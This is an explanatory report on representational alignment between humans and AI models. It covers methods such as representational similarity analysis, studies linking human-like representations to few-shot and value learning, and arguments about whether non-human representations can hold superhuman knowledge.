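# Which differences between human and AI representations should be kept, and who decides

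## What does it mean for a model to represent the world differently from people?

A representation is the internal state by which a person or a machine encodes a thing. When someone looks at a photograph of a whale, a pattern of activity runs through the visual areas of the brain, and a photograph of a cow sets off a different pattern. An artificial neural network given the same two photographs produces a long list of numbers for each, one number per unit in the network. In both brains and networks, the important property of a representation is how close it is to the others. If the whale's representation is close to the shark's and far from the cow's, the system will tend to apply what it has learned about sharks to whales.

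People and AI models group things in ways that match in part. Researchers call the degree of match between two systems' representations of the same items *representational alignment*. ICLR's *Representational Alignment (Re^4-Align)* (2026), a workshop at one of the main machine-learning conferences, counted 688 papers on such topics among the conference's 2026 submissions, up from 443 in 2025 and 303 in 2024. Much of this work measures the mismatch and then tries to reduce it, partly because models with more human-like groupings sometimes learn better from few examples.

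In this report, a *divergence* is any difference between how a model and a stated group of people represent the same things. A divergence might be a defect, a harmless quirk or something worth having. Measurement alone can't settle which, for reasons that depend on how the measurement works.

Scientists do not fully agree on what a representation is. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), Favela and Machery gave neuroscientists and psychologists short descriptions of brain activity, and the respondents were generally unsure whether to call it a representation. They concluded that the brain sciences should reform the concept or drop it. Richmond (2023) replied in a commentary that this conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about how scientific concepts work. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (2023), a survey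 with more than thirty authors from three fields, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues use a pragmatic definition, under which an internal response counts as a representation insofar as it plays a representation-like role in the system's behaviour. This is a little circular, but it is enough to work with because the experiments mostly test which things a system treats as alike.

### Comparing a brain with a network

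Nobody knows how to match the neurons in a brain to the units in an artificial network. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in small blocks of tissue, an electrode records a few cells, and a network's units correspond to neither. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed instead comparing the distances between the activity patterns that different stimuli produce in each system.

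In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers present the same items, say 100 photographs, to two systems, such as a brain and a neural network. They record each system's response pattern for each photograph. Then, within each system, they compute the distance between the patterns for every pair of photographs. The distance is often 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns, so identical patterns are 0 apart. The distances for all 4,950 pairs fill a square table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. Its rows and columns stand for photographs rather than neurons or units, so the brain's table and the network's table have the same layout and can be correlated. A high correlation means that pairs far apart in one system tend to be far apart in the other.

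RSA deliberately ignores the patterns themselves. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, using the old puzzle that what seems red to one person may seem green to another. As long as both people find red closer to purple than to green, they can talk about colour without trouble, and RSA would score them as aligned.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) note in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that the same kind of table can come from behaviour instead of brain recordings, including people's judgements of how different two things are. People can rate a pair or choose the odd one out among three. Someone who picks the cow from a whale, a shark and a cow is in effect judging the whale and the shark to be the most similar pair. With enough of these choices over enough triplets, researchers can build a map of the distances between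 items. For a network, they can use the activations to find the most similar pair in each triplet and count the remaining item as the network's choice.

In one of the earliest uses of RSA, Kriegeskorte and others showed the same pictures to rhesus macaques and people. They recorded from the macaques with electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that responds to objects, and scanned the people with fMRI. The raw recordings could not be compared, but the distance tables agreed. Muttenthaler and colleagues use this case to lay out the five things a researcher controls in nearly any such study: the items, the two systems, the measurements taken from each, the processed form of those measurements (here the distance table), and the function that reduces everything to one score.

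More recent studies are far larger. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises work by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements on 1,854 objects from human participants, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. They derived a 66-dimensional map for each. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related", and the models' maps aligned strongly with the human one. Both models are now several generations old, so the study is better evidence that the method works at scale than a guide to current systems.

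The basic method has barely changed since 2008. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) builds distance tables from human fMRI, macaque recordings and human similarity judgements, and compares each with tables from networks. Reporting the best score from all of a network's layers would overstate the match, so the paper adds a precaution by choosing the layer on one set of items and reporting the score on another.

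### Whale, shark and cow

To see what goes into the final number, suppose that people with no training in biology judge how different three animals are from one another, and a researcher extracts distances for the same animals from a model. Zero means identical and 1 means as different as possible.

| Pair | Lay group | Model |
|---|---|---|
| whale–shark | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| whale–cow | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| shark–cow | 0.9 | 0.9 |

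The Pearson correlation is the usual measure of how well one list of numbers tracks another. To calculate it, we first subtract each column's average from its entries, which gives −0.43, 0.17 and 0.27 for the lay group and 0.13, −0.37 and 0.23 for the model. We then multiply the entries row by row and add the products, which gives about −0.057. Dividing this by a term for the spread of the two columns, about 0.243, gives a correlation of roughly −0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1.

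The model scores badly by the usual measure, but it differs from the lay group only on the whale. Both place the shark and the cow far apart. The lay group puts the whale with the shark, presumably because both are big, finned and live in the sea, while the model puts it with the cow, another mammal. A zoologist would also group the whale with the cow, but a sailor wondering what might surface next to the boat has decent reasons to group it with the shark.

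None of this can be inferred from the score of −0.23. Swapping the two columns leaves the score unchanged, so it can't show which side has made a mistake, or whether either has. The score is *descriptive*, because it compares how these people and this model actually group the animals. How the animals ought to be grouped is a *normative* question, and answering it requires a standard from outside the table.

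The score also depends on the *reference population*, the people whose judgements fill the human column. If the lay group were replaced with zoologists whose distances resemble the model's, the correlation would jump to nearly 1 without any change to the model.

### Why the score moves

The result depends on the choice of items as well as the choice of people. If we add a hammer to the three animals, and the lay group and the model both place it at distance 1 from each of them, the correlation rises from −0.23 to about +0.30. They still disagree about the whale exactly as much as before, but the hammer adds three easy pairs on which they agree. A long list of easy pairs can hide almost any disagreement.

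Real studies run into subtler versions of the same problem. An object's shape and surface texture usually go together in natural photographs, so a person who relies on shape and a network that relies on texture can look well aligned until someone tests them on images where shape and texture conflict. Muttenthaler and colleagues also cite work on BERT, an early language model, in which certain neurons appeared to encode song titles in one dataset and the dates of historical events in another. The survey recommends a wide mix of natural and controlled items. It also describes "controversial" stimuli, which researchers pick or construct because the systems respond to them differently. These cases are the informative ones for anyone who cares about divergences, and an average over everyday items will mostly miss them.

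The score also depends on the choice of measure. Nili and colleagues recommend comparing only the order of the distances in a model and a brain, rather than assuming that the two sets of distances are linearly related. In the original three-animal table, the lay group's order is 1, 2, 3 and the model's is 2, 1, 3. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order, is +0.5. Cosine similarity, another common measure, gives 0.80. So the same six numbers can give a mildly negative score, a middling positive one or a high one, depending on the measure. Three animals is far too small a sample, and hundreds of items would make each measure steadier, but the measures would still disagree because each is sensitive to different things.

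Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of two systems, one that devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another that does the reverse. A regression that tests how well each system's activity can be predicted from the other's would rate them as identical, while representational similarity analysis (RSA) would rate them as very dissimilar. The systems hold the same information but emphasise different parts of it, so whether they count as different depends on what the researcher wants to know. The workshop organisers at ICLR (2025) wrote in their call for papers that there was "little consensus" on which metric best identifies similarity between systems.

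Some researchers adjust the model's features to fit the human data before they compute a score. This can remove the differences they are trying to study. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), the distance tables of different vision models typically correlated with one another at only 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting. Fitting each model to human odd-one-out choices on images of 1,854 objects moved the models towards a shared geometry, so a good score after fitting partly reflects the fitting itself.

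Context is the deepest of these difficulties and by far the oldest. Nelson Goodman, in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation of his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", argued that calling two things similar conveys little until someone says in what respect. Any two things share some property, so if one shared property were enough, everything would be similar to everything. Nor can similarity require sharing every property, because no two things do.

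Goodman showed that we can't measure similarity by counting shared properties. He treated a property as a class of things. In a universe that holds only the whale, the shark and the cow, the whale and the shark share two properties, because both belong to the class of those two and to the class of all three. Every other pair also shares two. In a universe of *n* things, every pair shares 2<sup>*n*−2</sup>. No pair is more similar than another until someone decides that some properties count for more, and that decision depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passenger about where they are going. In another of Goodman's examples, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds red. The colourless two look most alike, but one holds water and the other hydrochloric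 acid, while the red liquid is water with vegetable dye. Goodman is thirsty, so for his purpose the two glasses of water are the most alike.

He was suspicious of laboratory maps of similarity for the same reason. He thought such experiments create a standard of similarity at least as much as they discover one. This objection could apply to the lay group's 0.2 for whale and shark, which might have been quite different if the experimenter had asked how closely the animals were related.

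Psychologists have mostly treated context as something to model, which seems right because a judgement that varies with circumstances can still vary in a regular way. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, used an existing collection of judgements in which people had seen a central image surrounded by eight others and had picked the two most like it. They turned these judgements into odd-one-out problems with the central image as context. One problem has a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When the context image is a deer, people pick the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals. A model that reweighted its similarities according to the context image also picked the canoe, and across the whole task reweighting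 improved accuracy by up to 15% over a version without it.

Most vision models assign each image one fixed point, while people's representations shift. This difference may explain some of the measured divergence between people and models. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has a related limitation. Its standard table allows only one distance per pair, but people's judgements can depend on the direction of comparison. In experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky, participants judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

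### Answers, skill and values

A gap between representations is easy to confuse with other gaps, such as a gap in behaviour. *Behavioural alignment* is the degree to which a model's answers match or predict people's answers, errors included. Two systems can match perfectly in behaviour while working quite differently inside. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare them to quicksort and bubblesort, two sorting programs that work differently but return the same sorted list. A difference in answers does imply a difference in either the representations or how the systems turn them into answers.

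Matching people's answers is also a different goal from getting the answers right. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) call a system *human-level* if it equals or beats people's accuracy on a task, and *human-like* if its pattern of responses resembles people's, with similar mistakes, similar hesitation and a similar spread of opinion. A theorem-proving program can be human-level while using methods that no mathematician would use. The paper also draws on the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for describing a system: the problem it solves, the representations and procedures it uses, and the physical machinery that runs them. A machine can resemble people at any one of these levels and differ at the others.

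Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to answer questions from nine published AI tests on topics such as irony, humour and moral permissibility. On average, the participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time, so a model with a perfect score on those tests would be noticeably unlike the people who took them.

Representations also need to be distinguished from conclusions, because people can reach the same conclusion from different representations. Oktar and colleagues discuss the dispute between Galileo, who put the sun at the centre, and Pope Urban VIII, who put the Earth there. Early sun-centred and earth-centred models predicted similar positions for the planets in the sky, so followers of either would have given much the same answer to many practical questions. More data did not necessarily help settle the dispute. Observers found that the stars appear the same size all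 year. Earth-centred astronomers expected this because they thought the Earth stands still at the centre, while sun-centred astronomers took it as a sign that the stars are too far away for the Earth's motion to make a visible difference.

Oktar and colleagues use "divergence" for a difference in conclusions and "misalignment" for a difference in representations, so their "misalignment" is close to what "divergence" means above. In writing on AI safety, "misalignment" more often means that a system pursues aims its makers or users do not want. Oktar and colleagues' distinction is still useful. They point out that a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate the model's outputs and training favours the ones they like, acts on conclusions. It could leave a model with representations very unlike people's but no tendency to express them, which would make the difference harder to find.

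Last, *value alignment* means that a system acts in accordance with human values. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that human-like representations might help with this, and mention attempts to find and adjust the dimensions inside a model that relate to honesty. Any help would be indirect. A swindler has to share the victim's concepts fairly well to deceive them, and a model could likewise categorize the world just as people do and still act badly. Nor does a difference such as grouping whales with cows make a model a threat by itself.

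Muttenthaler and colleagues discuss the risks of closer alignment in a single paragraph near the end of their survey. One risk is that people may find it harder to tell a model's output from a person's. They also ask, without answering, which people a model should be aligned towards and what biases follow from that choice, which designers may make without noticing. A team that trained a model until its correlation with the lay group reached 1 would report an improvement, even though the model would group whales with sharks.

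## What is gained when a model's representations are brought closer to people's?

People choose most of the tasks that models perform and label many of the examples, so a model that already treats the same things as similar has less to learn. For example, a model that groups whales with sharks might learn quickly from people who do the same, even though the grouping is zoologically wrong. Researchers also hope for fewer failures on unfamiliar inputs, easier communication and faster learning of what people value.

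For some years the evidence looked contradictory, because several studies found vision models that scored low on representational alignment but still classified images very well. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) proposed an explanation in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. They begin by imagining a sixteenth-century alchemist who meets a modern chemist. Both know the same materials well, but the alchemist would probably learn little from watching the chemist run a reaction, because he has the wrong expectations about how the world works.

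### Why a middling match could be the worst

Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe a game in which Alice and Bob know the same set of objects, and each has their own sense of which ones are alike. Alice then sees a new object that Bob can't see. Bob has to work out where it belongs among the others, using only Alice's yes-or-no answers to questions of the form "is it closer to this one than to that one?" If the two share the same representations, each answer lets Bob rule out some of the places the object could belong. The number of answers he needs grows roughly with *d* log *n*, where *n* is the number of known objects and *d* is the number of dimensions along which they vary.

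If their representations differ, some of Alice's answers will mislead Bob. Suppose the lay group from the whale example plays Alice and the model plays Bob. Three animals allow three questions of this kind. In both representations, the shark is closer to the whale than to the cow, and the cow is closer to the whale than to the shark. But the whale is closer to the shark in the lay group's representation and closer to the cow in the model's, so one of the group's three answers is wrong according to the model's representation.

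The paper treats this like a noisy telephone line that flips each answer with probability ε. Information theory gives the useful content of each answer, in bits, as

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

Bob then needs about 1/C times as many answers as he would with a perfect match.

| Answers flipped | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed, relative to a perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
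| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 33% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Alice's answers can still help Bob at the bottom of the table, where most of them are wrong for him. If he knows that they are wrong 90% of the time, he can reverse all of them and be right 90% of the time. Her answers are useless to him only when they are right half the time, as coin flips would be. Category labels can be rewritten as answers to questions like these, so the same reasoning applies to *few-shot learning*, in which a model learns a new category from a handful of labelled examples. A plot of few-shot performance against alignment should therefore be U-shaped. High alignment is then sufficient for fast learning but not necessary, because a model with very low alignment can learn just as fast.

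The argument assumes that flips happen at random, but real divergences are usually more regular. The model in the whale example disagrees about whales every time, for the same reason, so it could learn to correct for the difference after a few examples. The left arm of the U is also hard to take literally. A model that disagreed with people on 90% of such questions would tend to put the things people find most alike furthest apart, and ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a model.

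The game also provides the main argument that shared representations make communication easier. The argument seems right within its limits, but it describes an idealised channel, and people and models did not exchange messages in the paper's experiments. Two people who group things differently can also offer definitions or point at examples, which the rules of the game don't allow.

### The U in 491 vision models

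To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths took 491 publicly available vision models trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They used over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people to measure each model's alignment. Then they trained a simple classifier on each model's representations, using between 1 and 80 labelled examples per category from CIFAR-100, another set of photographs, and tested how well it labelled the rest.

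The best-aligned models learned fastest, and the worst-aligned ones tended to learn faster than those in the middle. The same pattern appeared in accuracy on harder versions of ImageNet.

| Test images | Five most aligned models | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool most models (ImageNet-A) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys, statues and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
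| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These gaps are large, but each group has only five models, and the raw averages aren't adjusted for each model's general ability. Across all 491 models, after adjustment for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the squared distance from average alignment correlated with accuracy on these three image sets at only 0.11 to 0.24. Alignment was better at predicting learning from a single example, where it accounted for about 20% of the variation, a fair amount given how many other ways the models differ. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look much less like the photographs used to measure alignment.

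The data fit the theory more loosely than the shared U-shape suggests. In the theory, the bottom of the U is at 50% agreement, but in the statistical test it is at the average alignment of the 491 models, which could be somewhere else. The clearest examples on the left arm are the BEiT models, which learned mainly by filling in hidden parts of images and all had very low alignment and high few-shot performance. Their representations seem more likely to have a good structure of their own, in which a simple classifier can find the categories it needs, than to be close to mirror images of human ones.

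Comparing existing models also doesn't show whether alignment produced the faster learning or merely accompanied it. Larger models often had higher alignment, better few-shot performance or both. Pre-training on a bigger version of ImageNet tended to raise both, and so did learning from another model's outputs. To test whether alignment is the cause, researchers have to change a model's alignment and see what else changes.

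### Moving the lizards

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) brought vision models' representations closer to people's in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They had noticed that these models often capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, but miss broad ones. One standard model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. A model like this, shown a single lizard as an example of an animal, may well count plants as animals too.

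The researchers started with a strong vision model called SigLIP, which served as the "teacher", and 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made among photographs of 1,854 objects. They fitted a linear transformation to the teacher's representations to bring its choices, and its uncertainty between choices, as close as possible to people's. This raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. The practical ceiling was about 66.7%, because people disagree with one another. The researchers then used the teacher to pick the odd one out in ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs, each with two pictures from one broad cluster and a third from another. They trained a range of "student" models to reproduce these judgements, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

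Retraining made the students much more human-like. The researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, including some among images from broadly different categories. On these, the original students picked the same image as the majority of people 35% to 57% of the time, where chance is 33%. The retrained students did so 66% to 69% of the time, while an individual participant agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The retrained students also tended to be more uncertain about triplets that took people longer. The correlation was about 0.5, up from close to zero for most of the students. This might help with communication, because users could interpret a model's uncertainty much as they interpret a colleague's hesitation.

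Performance also improved. With one labelled example per category, 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset got better, and one model's accuracy at recognising pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Every model also improved on a test in which a classifier learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others. However, the SigLIP students got slightly worse on corrupted images and artistic renditions. When the paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) presented it as a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems", although the experiments did not measure trust.

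### Human structure or just good structure?

A student model might improve simply because it copies a strong teacher. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure with a teacher they had not fitted to human choices, and most of the gain in few-shot learning remained. Fitting the teacher to human choices added a smaller but statistically significant gain, which appeared in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. Human judgements therefore account for much less of the improvement than a before-and-after comparison suggests.

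Even the unfitted teacher had probably absorbed a good deal of human structure, because SigLIP learned from millions of images paired with text, and people presumably wrote most of that text. One student picked the same odd one out as people 34.9% of the time at first, 47.5% after learning from the unfitted teacher and 60.5% after learning from the fitted one. The rise to 47.5% shows that copying a good model can make another model more human-like without any similarity judgements. No teacher in this comparison had an excellent structure that was independent of people, so we can't tell from the experiment how well such a teacher would have done.

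More human data did not always help either. When the researchers trained students directly on the 4.7 million human choices, without the teacher, accuracy on ImageNet with one example per category was nearly always lower than the original model's. The students seem to have fitted the 1,854 photographs too closely. In another test, a model that started from random settings and learned only from the teacher's triplets matched human choices nearly as well as the others. But it reached 27% on ImageNet with one example per category, against 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. Evidently, a model can judge similarity much as people do and still lack much of the information it needs.

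The same model did nearly as well as the pretrained ones on some of the tests with unfamiliar breeds and other subtypes, where broad categories matter most. We should expect human structure to help here. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a hierarchy of English words that people compiled, so a model organised along similar lines has an advantage on any test built from it. Sucholutsky and Griffiths state that their argument assumes tasks that people design or can easily solve. They expect human representations to be less useful for problems such as protein folding, where a model needs to match the physics.

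### Learning what people value

The case for human-like representations seems strongest for human values, because people's judgments are by definition the right answers, at least if the goal is to predict what people approve of. An owner who scolds a household robot for stealing a sweet would want it to avoid other kinds of theft too, without having to try each one first.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied a small version of this problem in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another two hundred scored the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, honesty, fairness and loyalty. On each of 1,000 turns, a simple learning program chose one of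 ten actions, drawn from a set of 25, and received a reward close to the average human score. It estimated the score of an action it had not tried from the scores of similar ones. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 actions without further feedback.

The program took its similarity ratings from one of 20 language models, whose alignment with the human ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Higher alignment was associated with better choices among the new actions. For morality, the rank correlation between alignment and average reward was 0.63, and between alignment and the number of immoral choices it was −0.69. Results were similar for eight of the other nine qualities. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because how difficult an action is depends so much on who is doing it. When the researchers blended increasing proportions of the human similarity ratings into the language models'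 own, performance rose with alignment. This is better evidence that alignment improves performance than a comparison between models.

The results for safety during learning were less clear-cut. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, the better-aligned programs made slightly more choices that people scored below 50. Wynn and colleagues found that many of these choices scored just below 50, and that the same programs made far fewer very bad choices. In separate simulations that scrambled the similarities, a program whose similarities were inaccurate enough did worse than one that ignored similarity altogether.

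As a control, the researchers replaced the human similarity ratings with the length of each description in characters. This made stealing a quarter similar to wearing a scary costume to a costume party, because the two descriptions are about equally long. On new actions, the length-based program made 438 immoral choices in 1,000 turns, compared with 18 for the program that used human similarities. But when the reward was the length of the description, the length-based program earned more during learning, averaging 80 compared with 70.

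The usefulness of people's similarity judgments therefore depends on the task. Length is also a very weak baseline. The experiment did not test a map drawn from a legal code or by people who had thought hard about ethics, and such a map might have done as well as the survey's map or better. The experiment does show that a program can learn people's average moral scores faster if it starts with people's similarity judgments.

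### Making a language model less like a brain

If human-likeness matters to performance, removing it should make a model perform worse. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried removing it from BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with about one billion parameters, all small by current standards. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading eleven stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. They measured alignment by how well a linear formula can predict brain activity from a model's representations, rather than with the distance tables described earlier.

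The researchers attached a predictor to each model to predict brain activity from its representations. They then trained the model to change its representations so that the predictor failed, and used a second objective to keep the model good at predicting words. The comparison models went through the same procedure with the scans in shuffled order, so there was no real link between text and brain activity to remove. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the two models predicted words about equally well but differed clearly in brain alignment.

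On more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and discourse, the brain-misaligned models did significantly worse overall. They averaged worse in all five areas, but the difference was not significant in any single area. The results for GPT-2 were weak. They narrowly missed significance with the *Harry Potter* scans (p = 0.055) and were inconsistent when the other set of scans was used. The researchers also trained models to predict brain activity better. These models beat the shuffled-scan models in every setting, but the original, unmodified model did even better in some.

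Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for maintaining linguistic competence, but their experiment probably can't support this. Suppose that a patch of cortex responds differently to nouns and verbs. To make that patch's activity impossible to predict from the model, training has to erase or hide the difference between nouns and verbs in the model. The model will then do worse on a test of parts of speech because it has lost information about grammar, and any other procedure that removed the same information would presumably do the same harm. The control with shuffled scans doesn't rule this out, since those scans carry no information about the text. A stronger control would remove an equal amount of linguistic information that has no particular connection to the brain.

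The check on word prediction is also inconclusive, because it used held-out passages from the same stories. A model could still predict words in those passages after losing distinctions that matter elsewhere. The gains from brain training are more interesting, since they suggest that brain scans contain information about language that a small model can use. But these gains might also come from the extra information about language, and have little to do with the model becoming more brain-like.

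### Matching representations and matching answers

A model's representations only partly determine its answers, because a further step turns one into the other. In an image classifier, that step may be a set of weights that draws boundaries between categories. In a chatbot, it includes what later training has taught the model about which replies to give.

Two systems can therefore have similar representations and give different answers. In the extreme case, a model could reproduce the lay group's three distances exactly and still call the whale a cow, because a table of distances contains no names. Two of the student models that Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained are a milder example. The first had originally learned from ImageNet labels and the second from images paired with text. After retraining, they matched people's odd-one-out choices on broad categories about equally well, at 67.7%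 and 68.5%, but on ImageNet-A the first got about 15% of the photographs right and the second 37%.

It is just as common for different representations to produce the same answer, because an answer usually draws on only a small part of a representation. If we ask which of the three animals lives on land, the lay group and the model can both say the cow, although they disagree about the whale. The vision model that put lizards near plants could still tell categories apart. Given two pictures from one category and one from another, it chose the same odd one out as most people 88.7% of the time, but its score on broadly different categories was 36.1%. To name a lizard correctly, a model needs a boundary between lizards and plants, but that boundary can be narrow.

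Wynn and colleagues also gave the morality task to nine chatbots, which made almost no immoral choices. Most averaged fewer than one, and the worst averaged 2.9. Yet when the GPT-4 models among them rated how related two actions were, their ratings had an alignment of only 0.30 to 0.40 with the human similarity ratings. Such ratings are indirect evidence about the models' internal representations. Still, the models could identify which actions people disapprove of without rating similarity as people do, presumably because their later training had covered disapproval much more thoroughly than similarity.

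A developer who knows which questions a model will face can train and test the answers directly, and may not need to change the representations. Representations matter more for questions nobody anticipated, because a model tends to extend what it has learned to whatever it represents as similar. A classifier can name lizards and plants correctly in every test and still pick out a plant when someone shows it one lizard and asks for more animals.

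## Can a model's non-human representations hold knowledge that people lack?

Most of the benefits of human-like representations appeared on tasks that people had designed or could already do well. The same representations might hold a model back on tasks where it can do better than any person. In *Beneficial Misalignment*, a post on the MIT Poggio Lab's website, Cheung (2026) argues that models and people should diverge on such tasks. "Misalignment" here means a difference in representations, not in aims.

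Cheung accepts that similarity to people is a useful sign of competence in a model below human level. A robot that walks like a person, for example, is probably walking well, because people walk well. But once a model matches people, Cheung argues, requiring similarity limits it, because a system that must process information exactly as people do can't outperform them. Cheung therefore thinks researchers should judge advanced models by results such as cures and inventions, except for models meant to explain the brain, which should resemble it.

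A lot depends on the word "exactly". A system with human concepts could still beat people by working faster, remembering more or comparing more options. Partial alignment need not reduce performance either, since the vision models that Muttenthaler and colleagues made more human-like also improved on most tests. The most human-like models on Sucholutsky and Griffiths's U-shaped curve also learned fastest. Supporting Cheung's conclusion requires cases in which a model does better than people *because* it represents things differently.

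### Move 37

Cheung's example comes from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played a match of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, AlphaGo stunned the commentators with move 37. Cheung puts the probability of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and Cheung credits the win to the program's divergence from human expectations.

We can call Move 37 a good divergence only because Go's rules determine who wins regardless of anyone's opinion of the moves. The move's rarity can't have made it good, because a Go board has 361 points and most of the moves that no professional would consider are bad.

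A surprising move can also come from a familiar representation. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman performance: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. The paper treats Move 37 as an example of superhuman knowledge. But AlphaGo searched through many possible continuations before each move, so it might have found this one using concepts that any professional would recognise. Researchers have to look inside the models to tell these explanations apart.

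### Similarity to the brain beyond human level

If Cheung is right, models should become more brain-like as they improve, up to about human level, and then stop or reverse. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found roughly this pattern in vision. They began with Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks models partly by how well they predict the activity of neurons in the primate inferotemporal cortex. As models improved on ImageNet, they predicted the neurons better, up to about 70% accuracy, where they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that accuracy, better models predicted the neurons less well.

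The researchers then tested hundreds of models on recordings of neurons in monkeys that had looked at different parts of natural images. On a version of ImageNet, 111 of the models matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses about as well as MobileNetV3, a model from 2019. Higher accuracy and more training data went with a better match to the neurons among the less accurate models, but not among the more accurate ones, where the model's size and type were also unrelated to the match.

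For a third comparison, Linsley and colleagues used an online game in which people highlight the parts of a photograph that would help a virtual student recognise the object. They compared these parts with the pixels that most affected each model's decision. The best-matching model accounted for about half of the variation in what people highlighted, and the match dropped steeply among more accurate models. Some of those models used background textures, and others used labels or watermarks in the photographs.

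The results fit Cheung's prediction only loosely. An accuracy of 70% is probably below human level, so the decline seems to start too early to be explained by a limit on human ability. And a model that recognises an object by a watermark has learned something about a collection of photographs, which is hardly the kind of knowledge Cheung means. The decline is also reversible. When the researchers trained models to use the parts of images that people had highlighted, the models predicted the monkeys' neurons better. Still, Linsley and colleagues think that non-human visual strategies could be very valuable for tasks that evolution did not prepare people for, such as analysing biomedical images.

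In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) studied eight Pythia models, a family of small open language models, as the models trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 34 points in training, they measured how well each model's representations predicted activity in the human language network, a set of brain regions that respond to language much more than to music or arithmetic. The match rose sharply, peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, and then levelled off or declined, although the models continued to improve.

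The models' behaviour also became less like people's. The researchers had reading times from 180 people for each word of several stories, and people tend to slow down at words that are hard to process. Early in training, a model's difficulty in predicting a word tracked these delays. The relationship weakened once the models predicted words better than people do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of work on language in people and machines, describes the same trend in larger models. This is probably because models are trained on billions of words, including phrases that still slow down an ordinary reader.

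These models were superhuman only at guessing the next word, which people are not especially good at, and they were weak reasoners by current standards. Their match to the brain's language network followed their knowledge of grammar more closely than their world knowledge or reasoning, which kept improving after the match had peaked. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that this network mainly encodes the formal structure of language. If so, the later improvements would have done little to increase the match there, but they might have matched brain regions that the study did not cover. A plateau in one part of the brain is therefore weak evidence that a model's thinking has become non-human.

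Other studies found no plateau. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 language models with fMRI recordings and found that similarity to the brain increased with model size and with scores on standard tests. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) covered 14 open models and found that training them to follow instructions improved both their task performance and their match to the brain. Differences in how the studies measured similarity may explain part of the disagreement. The 2024 study used representational similarity analysis (RSA), and AlKhamissi and colleagues found that RSA was worse than their own method at distinguishing a model's response to real sentences from its response to random strings. They also found that size did not reliably predict similarity when they took the same number of units from each model.

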